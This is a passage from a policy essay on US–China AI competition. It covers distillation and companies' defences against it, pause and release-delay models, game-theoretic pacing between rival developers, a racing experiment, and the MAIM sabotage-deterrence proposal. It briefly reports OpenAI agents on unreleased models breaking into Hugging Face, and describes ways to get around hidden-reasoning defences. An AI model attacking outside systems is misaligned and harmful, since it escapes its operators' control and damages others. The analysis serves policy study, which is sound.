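### Can American companies stop the drafting?

On IFP's figures, stopping distillation would roughly double the US lead before any pause, to 13 months. That is near the bottom of the 12–24 month lead that Anthropic wants from blocking distillation and tightening chip controls together.

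Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers usually collect the outputs for distillation through the interface that AI companies sell to programmers. They need surprisingly little data. Epoch AI estimates that about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. American companies can't simply ban the technique, because it has many legitimate uses. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI offers customers tools for it.

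OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers extracting it. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests the amount of data distillers harvest has fallen by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

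Researchers have already trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Chinese customers can also reach Claude through resellers abroad, some of which sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data.

Hiding a model's reasoning does least to prevent others from copying its programming skill. When a model works on software, many of its actions, such as editing files and running tests, take place on the customer's computer, where the customer can see them even if the reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can train its own model on records of these actions, check the resulting code by running it, and use reinforcement learning to improve the model further. Alibaba's campaign, disclosed in September 2026, collected 151 million exchanges and concentrated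 on software engineering and long tasks. Programming is the skill a developer most needs to automate AI research, so the most dangerous capability may also be among the easiest to copy.

Even a large improvement in these defences would add only a few months to the time the United States could halt before China catches up. In Gan's model, halving the drafting rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. A participant in a discussion published by CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the United States probably can't stop distillation entirely and should concentrate on keeping American computing power from China. IFP recommends acting on both distillation and computing power.

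The other objection is that China may not depend on drafting as much as these estimates suggest, because its companies are good at saving computing power. DeepSeek's methods for doing so are widely admired, and companies with few chips have a strong reason to try risky ideas that might greatly reduce the number they need. Epoch AI still doubts that Chinese companies innovate faster than their richer American rivals. New ideas need expensive experiments, some of the best ideas bring larger gains at larger scale, and American companies can pay more for talent. American companies can also adopt Chinese innovations, especially when DeepSeek and others publish them.

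These are good reasons to doubt that China would overtake the United States if both were developing AI at full speed. They apply less to a US halt, because Chinese researchers could then catch up without innovating faster than Americans. Even modest progress would eventually close a fixed gap, and the eight-month result above shows how much the timing depends on the rate of that progress. Epoch AI also points out that ideas can spread quickly, citing a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

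### Input limits and release delays

ChinaTalk considers two milder policies than a halt. The first limits what companies put into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead under this policy but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last.

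IFP's figures imply that if American companies gave up half of the computing power they use for development, their sixteenfold advantage would become eightfold, and their expected lead before distillation would fall from 13 months to about 10. If distillation still closed half of that gap, about five months would remain. Keeping only a quarter of the computing power would leave a little over three months. These estimates extrapolate from the past relationship between computing power and capability, which may not hold once AI does much of the research. A country with more chips could then run more AI researchers, so giving up chips might shorten its lead more than it did before.

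The second policy is to delay releases. Suppose drafting, or learning from American models, puts China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American companies delay every release by six months. Chinese companies would get each new model to learn from six months later, so ChinaTalk expects the gap between the two countries' best available models to stay about the same.

Gan's equation gives the same answer if all drafting depends on released models. The follower would close in on the newest released model until releases resumed, then fall back to six months behind it. It would then be 12 months behind the models inside American companies. With the numbers from the earlier example, American companies would have gained about half of this extra lead eight months after the delays began. The real gain would be smaller because weights can be stolen and ideas can leak before a release.

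A release delay also leaves part of the danger in place. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models, so withholding those models from customers would not have prevented the attack. A delay does give a company more time to test what it sells, and perhaps a longer lead that it could use later for a real pause.

The AI Futures Project adds that slower development might preserve a lead. If American companies race to superhuman AI before their security is good enough, China might steal it immediately afterwards. Slowing down and quickly improving security could give them a larger lead when it mattered. The Project would also let companies speed up again if China was about to overtake them.

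### What a pause achieves, alone or together

Gan's fuller model covers both countries through the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists. If both race, the modeled probability of catastrophe is 80%, with most of the risk coming from the leader's systems. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing to safety work, the probability falls to 29%. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers it to 27%.

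The second country's participation seems to matter very little, but this result depends heavily on two of Gan's assumptions. The leader pauses just as its takeoff period begins, and the follower is harmless until it reaches the same point a year later. If the follower could already cause serious accidents, a one-sided pause would look worse.

The main advantage of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken. If both countries pause, the probability of catastrophe falls to 7% with a 24-month pause and to about 2% with a 36-month pause.

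These figures also hold only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI for defence. Otherwise, even a mutual pause leaves a high probability of catastrophe.

| Policy | First to finish ends all danger | Both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
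| Leader limits capability research to 5% of its computing power and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader keeps monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

When both countries continue AI development to the end, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on what the follower knows about safety. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the probability of catastrophe after a one-sided pause falls from 94% to 47%. The leader's lead then helps mainly by producing safety knowledge that the follower can use.

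The bottom two rows of the table are a problem for the AI Futures Project's view that a risk ceiling is the best rule if regulators can run it well. A ceiling delays development most when AI is very capable, which is when the Project thinks extra time is most valuable. In Gan's model, the follower uses that time to catch up, so two countries have highly dangerous systems instead of one. The Project recognises part of this problem, saying that more time at lower levels of capability might be better if defences against theft and distillation are weak.

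A year is useful only if safety research makes enough progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the twelve-month catch-up time as the longest delay a government can allow, and asks whether companies could also keep risk below roughly 1% a month. To meet both limits, safety research would have to reduce the danger of the final model about 57-fold. At the assumed productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, this would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so its actual productivity is unknown.

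### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

During a mutual pause, the capability gap stays fixed but computing power keeps growing. The later a country secretly resumed research, the more chips it would have. In Gan's example, where computing power doubles every six months, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years.

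An inspection system that was fast enough at the beginning can therefore become too slow. If the follower starts cheating after a year and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met a one-year standard for detection, but the follower is already ahead.

Gan uses a simple game to work out when both governments would keep their promise. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating 3.2, and an open race 1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to remove the temptation, because it lowers the expected value of cheating to about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2). A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

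As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that 32% chance, which costs more. After 18.9 months of the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months, the cost starts to exceed the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating instead of racing. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American–Chinese agreement, the pause would last five years.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement viable until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If computing power doubles every three months, the agreement fails after 10.9 months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the mechanism is more credible than any of these dates. The game also counts even being overtaken temporarily as a serious loss. In the same calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass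 the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. A government that cared only about who finishes first would therefore have much less reason to fear cheating.

More equal countries have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because its own research doesn't slow as it gets closer. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would accept that much if monitoring were as burdensome as in that example. If the two countries are equally capable as well, whichever cheats immediately takes the lead. An agreement is then possible only if a short lead isn't decisive. It can last until month 12.4 if a country would need a 12-month lead to gain a lasting advantage, but it can't begin if a six-month lead would be enough.

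In this model, a closer follower therefore leaves the leader less time to pause alone and makes an agreement to pause together harder to enforce. But a large lead can make an agreement fragile, because a country that expects to lose an open race gains less from cooperating. If the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50% to 60%, cooperation breaks down after 2.9 months instead of 18.9. This supports Salib's point that China would resist a deal that kept it in second place. Gan doesn't connect the size of the lead to the expected shares, so the model doesn't show which effect is stronger.

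The two countries could make an agreement last longer by including safety research in it. If the follower had to match the leader's safety work, and inspectors could verify this, cooperation would become safer and more valuable to both. In Gan's example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The stock of chips would still keep growing, and the AI Futures Project compares it to dry tinder because it could fuel very fast development if the agreement collapsed. In Plan A, the Project proposes to address this with an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

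## When two close rivals both hold back: a pacing game and an experiment

Two rivals might also slow down together without a treaty or inspectors if each can see what the other is doing and a disaster would ruin both. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two companies that care only about profit would do this. The paper appeared on 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei called on the industry to pace the frontier.

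The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, unlike the teams in the 2013 race model. A leader's decision to slow down can therefore depend on what it expects the follower to do next. An experiment from July 2026 recorded how people responded to their rivals in a simple race for small sums of money.

### Two companies and a safety threshold

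In the game, each company chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A separate threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can cope with. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing, so a company that races outruns it, while one that develops at speed g keeps level with it.

There is no danger as long as the stronger company's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard stays the same or grows as that AI becomes more capable. The weaker company's capability doesn't affect the hazard, but a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

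Until then, a company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. α is larger than β, so both companies earn more if they advance together. r is again the discount rate.

The companies do no safety research themselves, so slowing down gives safety time to catch up but doesn't make it advance faster. The companies also ignore the harm a disaster would do to others. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that cared about that harm would find it easier to keep holding back.

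### When racing pays

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1. If both pace, keeping level with safety, profits grow at only 0.5 but there is no danger. Racing together adds 0.5 to the growth rate. A constant hazard of 0.5 would cancel this gain, because a steady chance of losing everything lowers the growth rate of expected profits by the size of the hazard. Above that hazard, both companies do better if they both pace.

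If the rival instead races no matter what the leader does, its progress sets the leader back by the same amount whether or not the leader slows down. By slowing down, the leader gives up growth of α(1 − g) = 1, so it will do so only if the hazard is above 1.

These two comparisons produce three regions:

| Hazard | In the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, with no permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold |
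| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing in every position |

The plans in these equilibria depend only on the current positions of the two companies and the threshold, and each plan must be a best response to the other from any position. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

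In the middle region, both companies would prefer to pace together, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, entirely because of the rival's response. A leader that expects its rival to match its pace will slow down at half the level of danger it would require if the rival never stopped.

Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, companies are more patient, or safety progresses faster. Faster safety progress helps because a company gives up less by keeping level with the threshold. If g were 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But companies can still get stuck racing when safety advances almost as fast as they do, if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance.

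In the 2013 model, more enmity never made the race safer. In this game, stronger rivalry gives the companies more to gain from a truce, because racing together is less profitable when each takes more business from the other. With a constant hazard, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1. The companies could still fail to reach a truce, because racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1.

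### Waiting for the follower

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it is level with the leader. Its weaker system adds no danger in this game. If the follower slowed down, the leader's wait would be longer and less attractive. The leader decides whether to let the follower catch up. Once the companies are level at the threshold, both pace.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region. The leader's capability is 0.20, at the threshold, and the follower's is 0.10. The values of α, β and g are as before, and r is 3. They measure the value of each plan as a multiple of the leader's current rate of profit.

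If the leader races immediately, it keeps its lead and its prospects are worth 1/(r − α + β + 0.9) = 1/2.9, or 0.3448.

If the leader paces instead, the gap of 0.1 closes at a speed of 1 − g = 0.5, so the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader's profit stays constant, because its gain from its own slower progress equals its loss from the follower's faster progress. This safe period is worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3 = 0.1504. Discounting multiplies the value of everything that follows by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

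If the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader does best to resume racing too. Its later profits are then worth 0.55 × 0.3448, for a total of 0.3396. If both companies pace from then on, the later profits are worth 0.55 × 0.4, for a total of 0.3699.

| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races immediately | Races but never draws level | 0.3448 |
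| Paces until the rival is level, then races | Never stops racing | 0.3396 |
| Paces until the rival is level, then goes on pacing | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

The leader loses about 1.5% by slowing down if the rival never stops, and gains about 7% if the rival does. On these numbers, a leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will start pacing.

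The leader can't tell the two kinds of rival apart by watching them catch up, because both race at full speed until they draw level with it. So a follower's speed today is poor evidence that it would refuse to slow down later.

### Why a longer lead can make waiting less attractive

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the leader's choice in a phase diagram whose axes are the leader's distance above the threshold and its gap to the follower. Below the threshold, the leader races whatever the gap. At the threshold, it paces while the follower approaches. It paces there however far behind the follower is, because the diagram uses a hazard just above the upper cutoff.

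Slightly above the threshold, the leader's choice depends on the size of the gap. If the follower is close, the leader pauses while both the follower and safety catch up. If the follower is further behind, the leader keeps racing, though in some positions it later pauses. Far above the threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime. The pacing equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee safety, since under the same plans companies keep racing if they have already gone far beyond what anyone knows how to make safe.

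An appendix to the paper proves that widening the gap can never turn a leader that races into one that waits. The earlier example shows the effect even at the threshold, because its hazard of 0.9 is in the middle region. If the rival will pace once it is level, the paper's formula puts the value of waiting at

1/3 + (0.4 − 1/3) · e^(−6G),

where G is the gap. Racing is worth 0.3448 at any gap.

| Gap | Time until the follower is level | Value of waiting | Better than racing forever? |
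|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | No, by a little |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.339 | No |

Waiting stops being worthwhile at a gap of about 0.29. The further behind the follower is, the longer the leader's profit stays flat before the two companies can pace together.

This reverses the result of the 2013 model, in which the leader had no use for its margin except safety. Here a lead earns money, so a seven-month lead gives a company more room to pause than a one-month lead, but also more to lose by pausing. The margin argument's second premise, that the leader is willing to use its margin for safety, therefore matters a great deal.

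The result also depends on the follower being able to race at full speed up to the frontier. A real follower would probably slow down as it got closer, because drafting would help it less. If its own research advanced more slowly than g, it would never catch up with a leader that kept pace with safety, and the leader could hold back without giving up its whole lead.

### Threats and taking turns

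So far, the companies' plans have depended only on their current positions. If they can also respond to each other's past behaviour, both can pace under the threat that if either ever stops, both will race forever. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each company as racing together. Fear of a future race can therefore keep companies pacing now, though it doesn't extend pacing to lower hazards.

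This is a form of the counterweight argument in which each rival holds back because the other is ready to race if it doesn't. The follower has to be capable enough for its threat to matter. It also has to hold back for as long as the leader does, because threatening to race can't restrain the leader if the follower races anyway.

Remembering the past can also help companies cooperate in a dangerous way. If the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and the companies gain enough from their own progress (r plus the hazard is below α), both can earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One races above the threshold while the other waits, and then they swap. This exposes the public to a risk that pacing would have avoided.

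### Hidden models make restraint harder

The threat works only if each company can see when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh account for unreleased models by adding a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it.

A company that breaks the arrangement can now race unseen for a time L. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps until a disaster happens. A longer lag gives the cheater a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

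Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, as it would without one. Above the upper cutoff, the companies can sustain pacing at any lag, because even a company that expected never to face retaliation would find racing too dangerous. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard and the values of α, β, g and r used above, the paper's formula gives these limits:

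| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Hidden lead a cheater could build in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any lag | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any lead |

The time units don't correspond to months, so the table doesn't show how much secrecy AI companies could tolerate. It does show that the limit is sensitive to the hazard rate. When the hazard rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the tolerable lag becomes about seven times longer. Companies that think the danger is moderate therefore need to see each other's work much sooner than companies that think it is severe.

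The companies could also end up racing at any lag, however high the hazard, if they start level and each expects the other to race. Neither could reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because its rival's system would still be at the frontier.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related game in which a company that stops can't start again. If monitoring is very noisy, news that one company has stopped reaches the other too slowly for it to respond in time, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. These equilibria disappear when each company can see perfectly what the other is doing. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each company thinks it is that the other is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but when it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

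One remedy is for outside evaluators to track what companies are developing before they deploy it, as Amodei and Altman have promised to allow. Fudenberg and Koh expect this to shorten or remove the lag, which would let companies sustain pacing under a wider range of conditions. But the evaluators' findings have to reach the rival. An evaluator who reports only to the company, or only to the American government, won't reassure a Chinese developer. Evaluators in American companies also can't tell the Americans what is being trained in China.

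Release delays also lengthen the time during which rivals can't see how capable a company's systems are. Without evaluators, those rivals may find it hard to tell a careful company from one that is secretly racing.

The game probably understates the harm of secrecy, because it treats internal models as harmless until deployment. The Hugging Face break-in showed that they can do harm before then, so a company that raced in secret could cause the disaster before its rival noticed anything.

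### An experiment with Safe and Unsafe moves

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's game calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simpler race. They recruited 471 participants online, 340 of whom completed the experiment, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The researchers paired participants at random and had each play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The choices also earned points:

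| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied received 50 each. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept their points and faced no risk.

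The payoffs partly resemble the middle region of the pacing game. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60%, and 7 when it was 90%. At 60%, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could expect 27 points from always choosing Unsafe, but only 5.4 from always choosing Safe. If the rival always chose Safe, the player could expect 59 points from doing the same and about 49 from always choosing Unsafe. So at that risk level, if players could choose only between these two fixed strategies, each would do best by matching the other.

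Real players had other options, which made always choosing Safe easy to exploit. Against a rival who did so, a player could choose Unsafe once, then copy them, and win by half a step at little risk.

### What the experiment found

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict how they played.

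The researchers added the 10% group later, after people's behaviour didn't match their original model. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, more often than the other groups. The difference from each of the other groups was just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but it was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics. The groups differed in nationality as well as risk, since about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

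In exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after their predictions had failed, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest model, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8 and would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. This estimate applies to participants who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average. Simpler models gave coefficients of 0.83–0.86.

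Copying worked in both directions, since participants were also more likely to choose Safe after their rival had. So they behaved somewhat like companies in a pacing equilibrium, even though nobody asked them to cooperate and the risks their rival took couldn't hurt them.

The researchers also found that participants tended to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. In the fullest model, each step ahead had a coefficient of −0.296, which would reduce a 50% chance of an Unsafe choice to about 43%. This is the finding in the paper's title, but it is fragile. It was barely significant (p = 0.048), and when the researchers left out each participant's first-round choice, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (p = 0.113).

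The −0.296 also applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding up the model's coefficients gives quite different effects in the other cases:

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead on the log odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 |
| Participant chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Participant chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 |
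| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 |

Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In a simpler model that averages over all four cases, the coefficient was slightly positive (0.065) and not significant. The data therefore suggest that people who are behind may be the first to abandon caution when both players have been careful, but not that falling behind drives unsafe development in general.

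The copying result is stronger but also uncertain. In the preregistered mixed-effects model, which accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the rival's last move had a coefficient of only 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may be due to some pairs playing more aggressively throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

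The researchers also modeled how strategies spread through a population when people imitate successful players. The model reproduced the broad differences between the three groups, but only after the researchers had used the same data to choose its strategies and fit its parameters, so it doesn't test the findings independently.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less safe, because it had no comparison group that played alone. The stakes were also small, with a bonus of at most £5. Only the winner risked losing everything, so a player could avoid the danger completely by losing. Losing a race to develop AI would give no protection from a disaster that ruins leader and follower together.

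### From two companies to two countries

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though they don't model it. For the comparison to work, each government would have to make its own companies act as one. If a third developer refused to pace, one rival's restraint would no longer be enough to keep the frontier at the threshold.

In Amodei's plan, as in the first half of the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down and the follower closes in. But Amodei would slow down only by the amount of the lead, which implies speeding up again before China gets ahead. In the game, the leader accepts a tie, and the pacing that makes the tie worthwhile begins only then. An American government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" would consider a tie much worse than the game assumes, and might prefer to race even against a follower that was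 willing to stop.

Bessent's objection that "the Chinese won't pause" is about this second half. If he is right, slowing down is the 0.3396 case and the leader should race, at least when the danger is moderate. But China's current speed is weak evidence that he is right, because a follower that planned to pace later would also be racing now.

It would be more informative to know how dangerous the Chinese government thinks AI is. In the game, every player knows the hazard. If Beijing thought it was below the lower cutoff, China would have no reason to slow down after catching up, whatever the United States had done. If Beijing thought the danger was moderate, its decision might depend on whether it could see that American companies were really holding back.

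A credible commitment can also help. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model of competing AI companies. The researchers behind it conclude that if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. The experiment offers weak support for this, since people tended to answer a Safe move with another Safe move.

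Whether slowing down is worthwhile for American companies therefore depends on both how far behind China is and what it does when it catches up. China could give them better evidence of what it would do by announcing the capability level at which it would start to pace, and letting outsiders check.

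## Deterrence by rivals: the "Superintelligence Strategy" proposal

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, a company holds back because its rival would otherwise start racing. A country too far behind to race could instead threaten to sabotage the leader's project before it is finished. This is the strongest form of the counterweight argument, because it would give the leader a reason to hold back no matter how far ahead it was.

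### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described such a threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly led Google, and Alexandr Wang then led Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it.

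A threatened state would act because the leader might use superintelligence to build weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of the system and bring disaster on everyone. Its responses could range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. It would begin with the milder ones, which would warn the leader and give it a chance to stop. A leader that expects its rivals to wreck the project has less reason to attempt it.

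Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that states would resort to sabotage with or without a doctrine, but that agreed escalation steps, talks about limits, and inspections would make sabotage less likely to end in war. They hope this can hold off a dangerous bid for some years, until states build something easier to verify.

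The idea of attacking data centres predates "Superintelligence Strategy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Yudkowsky wanted an agreement first, backed by force, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues start with the threat and hope that it leads to an agreement.

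### What a failed bid costs the leader

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for the nuclear case. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers a nuclear war that costs D. The attempt costs I either way. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

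When the victim can almost certainly retaliate, π is close to zero and hardly any prize is large enough. The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI, because if a state reaches AGI first and controls it, the loser cannot retaliate.

MAIM moves the strike to before the project is finished. The same formula then applies if π is the chance that the project survives sabotage and D is what the leader loses if it doesn't. For an attempt that costs 1, the prize has to be worth at least this much:

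| Chance that the bid succeeds | Failure means nuclear war (D = 100) | Failure does moderate damage (D = 5) | Failure costs no more than giving up (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 7 | 2 |
| 10% | 910 | 55 | 10 |

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND think the last column is roughly right. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their objection that a state would lose about as much by halting voluntarily as by being sabotaged, because it loses its programme either way. A leader in that position would go ahead even with a 10% chance of success if it valued dominance at more than ten times what it would give up by trying.

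Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage should apply only to especially risky methods, so a leader can avoid it by using safer ones. This is a good answer, because a leader that avoids the risky methods keeps its models, chips and customers and has much to lose by using them. But it works only if rivals leave ordinary AI development alone, because the leader gains nothing by holding back if they sabotage that too.

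### Seeing the project and stopping it

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that AI lacks most of them. One of these features is visibility. A missile launch is easy to see, but a state might train AI in hidden or scattered data centres, and even if rivals can see a project, they may not be able to tell how dangerous its system is.

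Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that most AI companies have such lax security that a capable state can learn what they are doing. This seems right for now, but a government also has to understand what its spies report. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they could watch an American project closely and still misjudge it.

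The rival also needs time to respond. MIRI's David Abecassis argues that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this process taking months to years. Delaney adds that a very slow transition would also be a problem for the theory, because the leader might never gain a decisive advantage and nobody would need to threaten it.

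Rivals will probably find it harder to detect an AI project as training requires fewer chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and fewer than 30 at the fast rate. A rival would struggle to find 30 chips, and would have even more trouble confirming that it had found them all.

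The rival also has to strike before training ends. Barnett points out that a finished model can run on a small cluster of chips and is easy to copy, so destroying the data centre that trained it may achieve little. Wildeford and Delaney say that even if the rival strikes before then, the targeted state can rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere.

Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American development by at least six months. A six-month delay would let a follower about seven months behind almost catch up. But the leader could then resume development, so the delay mainly gives the two governments time to negotiate.

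### Would anyone carry out the threat?

China's threat to sabotage American data centres is believable only if the United States can't deter China from carrying it out. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could. In 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

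Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on proof of who was responsible. A leader that fears sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never identify the saboteur. This response helps with covert sabotage but not with a missile strike. Even covert sabotage would have few suspects, because only a few states could carry it out and one of them would have made the threat.

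Defenders of MAIM compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. They also argue that American warnings of a nuclear response have helped to protect the American power grid from cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly which attacks would trigger one. If so, the same warnings could protect American data centres, as Wildeford and Delaney expect, so the critics have the stronger argument on this point.

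Rehman and colleagues also object that governments regard training AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. They call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence, because the bid for total power is the aggression, and that attitudes will change as governments grasp the stakes. Mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. But attitudes would have to change before a bid succeeded, and a government that recognised the danger late might have no practised response short of war.

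### A line that blurs

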